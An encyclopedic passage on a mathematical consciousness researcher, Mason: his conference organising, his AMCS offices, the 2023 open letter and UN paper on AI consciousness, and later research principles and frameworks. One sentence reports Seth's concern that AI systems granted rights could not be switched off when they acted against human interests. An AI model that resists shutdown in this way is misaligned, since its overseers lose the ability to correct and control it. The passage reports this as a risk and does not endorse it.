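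The largest event Mason is documented as organising is MoC3, held at Stanford. In OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness 2022* (2022), the advisory board gives "particular thanks to Dr Mason" for leading the work. The conference had about 45 talks over four days, including a keynote by Tononi. In his own talk, Mason presented his four tests of model unity and the postulate behind EFE minimisation, so that others could consider whether the postulate describes a self-evident property of consciousness.

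One afternoon included an Oxford "showcase" for guests from foundations and Silicon Valley, with a private introduction to the field, a talk by Grindrod, drinks and dinner. Kremnitzer was looking for money for the Oxford centre that year, so the organisers may well have hoped to raise funds.

The Stanford programme was broad. Stuart Hameroff attributed consciousness to quantum events in microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons, and Donald Hoffman presented a theory in which conscious agents come before space and time. One abstract describes the "agroecological" way of life at Dayalbagh in India as a practical realisation of its quantum model. This openness helps bring isolated researchers together, but a place on the programme is weak evidence that a theory is sound, and this applies to Mason's talks as well.

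The announcements of the two latest meetings list Mason as a committee member. He is one of eight in PhilEvents' *Models of Consciousness 6*, for the meeting at Hokkaido University, and one of eleven in DGPhil's *Models of Consciousness conference (MoC7) 2026*, for Copenhagen. Wanja Wiese, another of the organisers, circulated the same Copenhagen list on 22 May 2026 in *Call for Registration* (2026). That year's themes included AI and large language models. According to the Centre for the Philosophy of AI's *Models of Consciousness 2026*, the organisers also planned to work on a shared "methodological and conceptual consensus", inspired by the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics.

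### The association and its offices

The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS) dates from 8 January 2021, when its founders adopted a constitution. They announced the association that April, and OMCAN became an institutional partner. By then the field had conferences, workshops, online seminars and journal issues, and the founders wanted one body to bring these together.

AMCS describes itself as an international association of scientists and philosophers. It has five goals:

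- to connect researchers in a cooperative rather than competitive atmosphere;
- to support open-minded research while insisting on scientific quality;
- to guide discussion of the field's purpose, and help to avoid and resolve personal conflicts within it;
- to explain the field to other scientists, students and the public;
- to raise money for research and work with people who are trying to set up research centres.

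The constitution also includes an environmental commitment, which AMCS fulfilled for the Stanford meeting through a levy on registration fees. The levy raised €5,700 to offset about 248 tonnes of greenhouse gases.

AMCS had over 150 researchers in April 2023. In August 2024, Kleiner put the number at more than 200 in *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*.

Mason's highest documented office in AMCS is vice chair of the board. Lenore Blum, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, opened the Stanford conference in September 2022 as AMCS president. The signatures on AMCS's open letter of 26 April 2023, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*, give the fullest list of officers: Blum as president, Kleiner as board chair, Mason as board vice chair and Lorenz as treasurer.

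That September the president, board chair and vice chair sent a paper to the United Nations, though AMCS's notice gives their offices but not their names. A news report from late 2023, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in part, calls Mason a "board member". No dated source calls him president, and it is unclear which office, if any, he has held since 2023.

Kleiner is the colleague whose work overlaps most with Mason's. They shared the first FQXi grant, edited the special issue, served on the AMCS board and helped organise the 2025 and 2026 conferences. Kremnitzer worked with Mason on the network, the grant and the special issue, and Durham worked with him on the grant and the special issue. Mason does not seem to have developed a joint theory with any of them. Kremnitzer and Kleiner did collaborate on theory, and Kremnitzer's talk at Stanford about consciousness and quantum collapse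 drew on their joint work.

### Comparing theories of consciousness

Mason has also worked on the problem of having too many theories of consciousness. The 2023 open letter mentions "over 30" models and theories in the peer-reviewed literature. Kleiner later counted at least 39, based on a list by Mason that covers only scientific theories in journals related to the field. Kleiner says the total would be much higher if metaphysical theories were included.

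Mason also seems to have wanted a way to judge which theories of consciousness are better. In September 2022 he gave a talk called "Setting the Benchmark Test in Mathematical Consciousness Science" at a symposium on the mathematics of neuroscience. The talk is on OMCAN's video page. The network's list of pages also includes a "MoCs & ToCs Evidence Platform" (models and theories of consciousness). The name suggests a place to collect evidence on competing theories, but nothing directly connects Mason to the platform, and it is unclear whether it was ever used.

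Such a test could be demanding, judging by Kleiner's own work. Experimenters usually learn what people experience from what they say or do. Kleiner argues that a theory must therefore explain why these measures work. Otherwise, it may be possible to change the part of the brain that, according to the theory, produces the experience without changing what the person reports. The report would then no longer match the experience the theory predicts.

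Kleiner thinks that almost every existing theory fails this requirement. EFE minimisation appears to fail it too, because it does not explain how a person comes to report the content of an experience.

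## The 2023 appeals to put consciousness research into AI policy

In 2023 AMCS appealed twice for consciousness research to become part of the world's response to AI. In April it published an open letter to the technology sector, scientists and society, which Mason signed as vice chair of the association's board. In September the association's president, board chair and vice chair sent a paper to the United Nations (UN).

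### The open letter

AMCS published *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research* on 26 April 2023, shortly after another open letter had called for a pause in giant AI experiments. AMCS took no position on a pause. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems are gaining capabilities much faster than people are learning to understand them or to align them with human values.
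2. Large language models are neural networks inspired by the cortex, and developers will inevitably build systems that reproduce more of the brain's higher-level architecture. It is therefore no longer science fiction to imagine AI with feelings, or even with human-level consciousness.
3. Consciousness would probably give AI new capabilities that even its developers do not expect, which would affect how well society can control it. It would also give AI "a place in our moral landscape", with legal and political consequences.
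4. The public and governing bodies therefore need to know whether and how AI systems can become conscious.
5. To find out, researchers need tools that work on artificial systems, including mathematical models of how consciousness relates to physical systems. Consciousness research must speed up to provide them.

The weakest part is the suggestion that conscious AI is getting close. The signatories cite a paper on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, as evidence that AI already has human traits. But a system could have this ability without feeling anything. They also mention unexpected abilities that had already emerged in AI systems. Nobody had shown that those systems were conscious, so the abilities are not evidence that consciousness would add more.

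The conclusion does not depend on these claims, though. If there is a realistic chance that some AI systems are or will be conscious, and the answer affects how people should treat and control them, it is worth trying to find out. How much to spend is a harder question, and the letter includes no estimate of what an answer would cost or how long it would take. AMCS was also asking for support for its own field, which is a reason to want such an estimate, though it does not make the argument wrong.

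Mason signed with the three other AMCS officers, Blum, Kleiner and Lorenz. More than 150 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the neuroscientists Karl Friston and Anil Seth, and many of the people Mason had worked with at Oxford and on the conferences. The signatories agreed that the question of whether a machine can be conscious needs more research, but they did not have to agree on the answer.

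The letter got a fair amount of press coverage, including in Forbes and the engineering magazine E&T. Fox News' *Experts warn AI creators should study human consciousness in open letter* reported the request for mathematical tools. The BBC's *AI creators must study consciousness, experts warn* was more cautious, and followed the line about science fiction with a reminder that most experts thought AI was nowhere near that level. It also mentioned Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google fired the year before after he claimed that one of its language models was sentient. The report does not mention Mason.

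### The paper for the United Nations

On 28 September 2023, the three AMCS leaders submitted a paper in response to a UN call for papers on global AI governance. They asked the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, formed the following month, to treat consciousness as a key issue. The three were Blum, Kleiner and Mason, if they still held the offices they had held in April.

The paper covers seven topics: safety, ethics, regulation, legislation, analysis, public perception and social unrest, and opportunities and choices. AMCS connected these to existing principles on AI from UNESCO and the OECD. It released only the conclusion, so the arguments under each heading are not public. The news site Technology Times, in an article on the appeal, lists some questions that would fit under them:

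- Would it be acceptable to switch off a conscious AI after using it?
- Could it suffer, and what would it need?
- Should the law hold it responsible for deliberate wrongdoing, or give it the same rights as a person?
- How should researchers help a public that may be confused by chatbots that behave like people?

The conclusion is more careful than the open letter. It starts by acknowledging that scientists do not know whether any AI systems are or will be conscious. The AMCS leaders then ask scientists to establish the boundary between conscious and unconscious systems "as a matter of urgency". Their main recommendation is that global AI governance should include initiatives to speed up consciousness research. They add that AMCS and the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, a broader body for neuroscientists, philosophers and others, should advise.

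In the paper, the AMCS leaders also describe an "extreme asymmetry in expenditure" and claim that shifting a very small part of global research budgets would transform the funding of consciousness science. The published conclusion gives no figures, so the size of the imbalance is unclear, but the claim is plausible for a field this small. The FQXi grant towards a centre at Oxford was only about $195,000, and Technology Times reported that no grants had been offered in 2023 for studying AI consciousness in particular. But even a large increase over the field's previous funding might not be enough to find the boundary.

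On 2 October the office of the UN's technology envoy confirmed that the paper would serve as "foundational material" for the advisory body. This seems to have had little effect. The body's final report, the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), makes seven recommendations, and none of them is about consciousness. They propose:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue
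- an exchange for AI standards
- a network for building countries' AI capacity
- a global fund
- a framework for training data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat

Consciousness is also missing from the report's summary and its discussion of risks. The advisory body had 348 experts rate their concern about 14 kinds of harm from AI, from disinformation to the loss of human control over autonomous systems. The list did not include harm to AI systems themselves. The discussion of risks comes closest to the AMCS paper in its concern that highly personalised AI could make people isolated or addicted, which could happen whether or not the AI feels anything.

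One possible reason is that the advisory body chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact", while AMCS's main point was that scientists do not yet have the facts. The proposed scientific panel could still take up the subject, because its job would include identifying areas that need more research.

### What Mason said himself

The letter and the UN paper are joint statements, and there is no record of which parts Mason wrote. He also spoke to the press. *Nature* covered the UN appeal in December 2023 under the headline "AI consciousness: scientists say we urgently need answers". Technology Times paraphrases Mason as saying that neighbouring sciences, such as the study of consciousness, need to advance alongside AI because it is progressing so fast.

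This claim is more modest than those in the open letter. Someone could accept it while thinking that conscious AI is far off or will never happen. It also fits Mason's research, since his theory leaves open which systems are conscious and so could not provide the boundary that the UN paper calls for. Mason appears to have made no further public statement on AI policy since 2023.

### Research with limits

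AMCS asked for faster research and did not discuss whether the research could do harm. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, treat that possible harm as the central problem. They agree with AMCS that nobody can be confident about which AI systems could be conscious, and that understanding and testing for AI consciousness should be a research priority. But they call such research "dual-use" because knowledge that helps developers avoid creating systems that suffer could also help careless developers create them, possibly in very large numbers, since software is easy to copy.

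The philosopher Thomas Metzinger concluded in 2021 that there should be a global moratorium on this research. Butlin and Lappas disagree, for two main reasons. If researchers could identify something that consciousness requires, developers could deliberately leave it out. And developers could create a conscious system by accident even if nobody studied consciousness. Their example is the Perceiver, an AI architecture whose designers unintentionally included some elements of the workspace described by global workspace theory.

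They propose five principles, which they want organisations to adopt voluntarily and in public:

- **Objectives:** give priority to research that helps to prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI and to understand the benefits and risks of consciousness in AI.
- **Development:** try to build conscious AI only if this would contribute significantly to those aims, and with safeguards against suffering.
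- **Phased approach:** move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, with strict safety protocols and outside experts.
- **Knowledge sharing:** publish results, but hold back details that would help irresponsible people to build conscious systems.
- **Communication:** avoid overconfident claims, and acknowledge uncertainty.

The AMCS appeal overlaps most with the first of these. Neither the open letter nor the published conclusion of the UN paper contains anything like the restrictions on building systems or sharing results. AMCS addressed the technology sector, scientists, society as a whole and the UN, while Butlin and Lappas focus on research organisations, including AI companies with no interest in consciousness, because those companies might create it inadvertently.

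The principle on communication also applies to the appeals. Butlin and Lappas object both to hype and to confident dismissals, such as a chatbot trained to insist that it cannot possibly be conscious. The UN paper does well by this standard because it begins with what science does not know. The open letter does less well because its word "inevitable" is stronger than its evidence supports. Butlin and Lappas also warn that attention to AI consciousness could take resources away from other work on AI safety and ethics. AMCS's argument that consciousness research needs only a tiny share of research budgets partly answers this concern.

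In February 2025, more than 100 people, including the actor and writer Stephen Fry, backed the five principles in an open letter, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Macao News (2025) reports that some signatories worked at companies such as Amazon. By then there was a second public campaign on the subject, with a more cautious message than AMCS's.

### The view that consciousness needs life

Anil Seth signed the AMCS letter, but he thinks conscious AI is unlikely with anything like today's technology. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He also thinks it is a bad idea to try to create conscious AI, or to create AI that only seems conscious.

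Butlin and Lappas summarise part of Seth's reasoning. He holds that the brain constantly predicts the state of the body and the world to keep the organism alive. In living things, he argues, this prediction depends on the material that carries it out and is continuous with metabolism, the process by which cells maintain themselves. A computer could run a similar predictive model without maintaining itself, so on his view it would lack what matters for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth also discusses psychological biases that can lead people to overestimate how likely AI is to become conscious.

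This seriously challenges the open letter's reasoning about the brain. If Seth is right, copying more of the brain's architecture in software may not bring AI any closer to consciousness. Other signatories, such as Michael Graziano, take a very different view. Graziano has called his attention schema theory "a foundation for engineering artificial consciousness", although he often presents it as an explanation of why people think they are conscious, not of consciousness itself.

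But Seth agrees with AMCS that the question matters, and he thinks it matters even if no AI is ever conscious. People who believe that an AI companion has feelings are easier to exploit. Treating such a system as if it had no feelings could also be bad for the people who do it. And if society gave AI systems rights, it might be unable to turn them off when they acted against human interests. These concerns are close to the UN paper's topics of safety and public perception.

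Mason's conclusion about building conscious AI goes further than that of AMCS, which asked only for research. It is also stricter than Butlin and Lappas's, which would allow some experimental systems under tight conditions. They disagree partly about whether researchers can learn enough without building such systems. Butlin and Lappas think substantial progress will probably require them, but that reason is much weaker for someone who expects ordinary computers never to be conscious.

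### The question in late 2026

Three people who signed the 2023 letter, Seth, Chris Frith and Henry Shevlin, are among the 14 authors of a large attempt to organise the disagreement. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, set aside what consciousness ultimately is and ask which features of a system's organisation go with which experiences. They sort theories by the level of description that each one treats as decisive:

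1. the system's behaviour
2. the computations behind that behaviour
3. the causal structure of the system itself
4. the organisation of a living organism
5. the organism together with its environment

For each level they list indicators that an AI system might or might not have. A Bayesian model then combines the evidence from these indicators with how much credence the user gives each level. The result is a weighted average, so it depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a language model has a 60% chance of being conscious if consciousness depends on computation, but only a 1% chance if it depends on being a living organism. Someone who puts 80% of their credence on computation and 20% on the organism gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 48%. Someone with the opposite weights gets about 13% from the same evidence.

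In the illustrative assessments by Chandaria and colleagues, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 1% to roughly 80%. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not an estimate of the probability. It also shows that science is still far from the boundary that AMCS asked for in 2023. More data about AI systems would help, but much of the spread comes from disagreement over which theories to believe.

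The open letter had suggested that consciousness would give AI new capabilities. Chandaria and colleagues make a more careful claim in the other direction, which is a better argument for urgency. Many of the features that theories associate with consciousness are also useful for general intelligence. At least according to some theories, more capable AI could therefore become a stronger candidate for consciousness even if nobody is trying to make it conscious.

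Researchers on the mathematical side of the field have also taken up the question. BAMΞ's *AI Consciousness Sprint*, a research programme at Bamberg, began its first phase in June 2026. Its organisers reason that AI systems are defined by formal structures, so a rigorous answer may need mathematics. They ask whether AI systems can be conscious, which kinds of computation that would require, whether there can be reliable tests, and whether conscious AI would pose a particular existential risk. Kleiner is listed as a speaker, with a talk on direct tests for consciousness in animals, infants and AI.

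Another of the programme's questions is what experiences an AI system would have, if it had any. Mason's theory is about this kind of question, but he is not among the listed speakers. He also did not co-write the framework by Chandaria and colleagues, and there is no evidence that the 2023 appeals led to either project.
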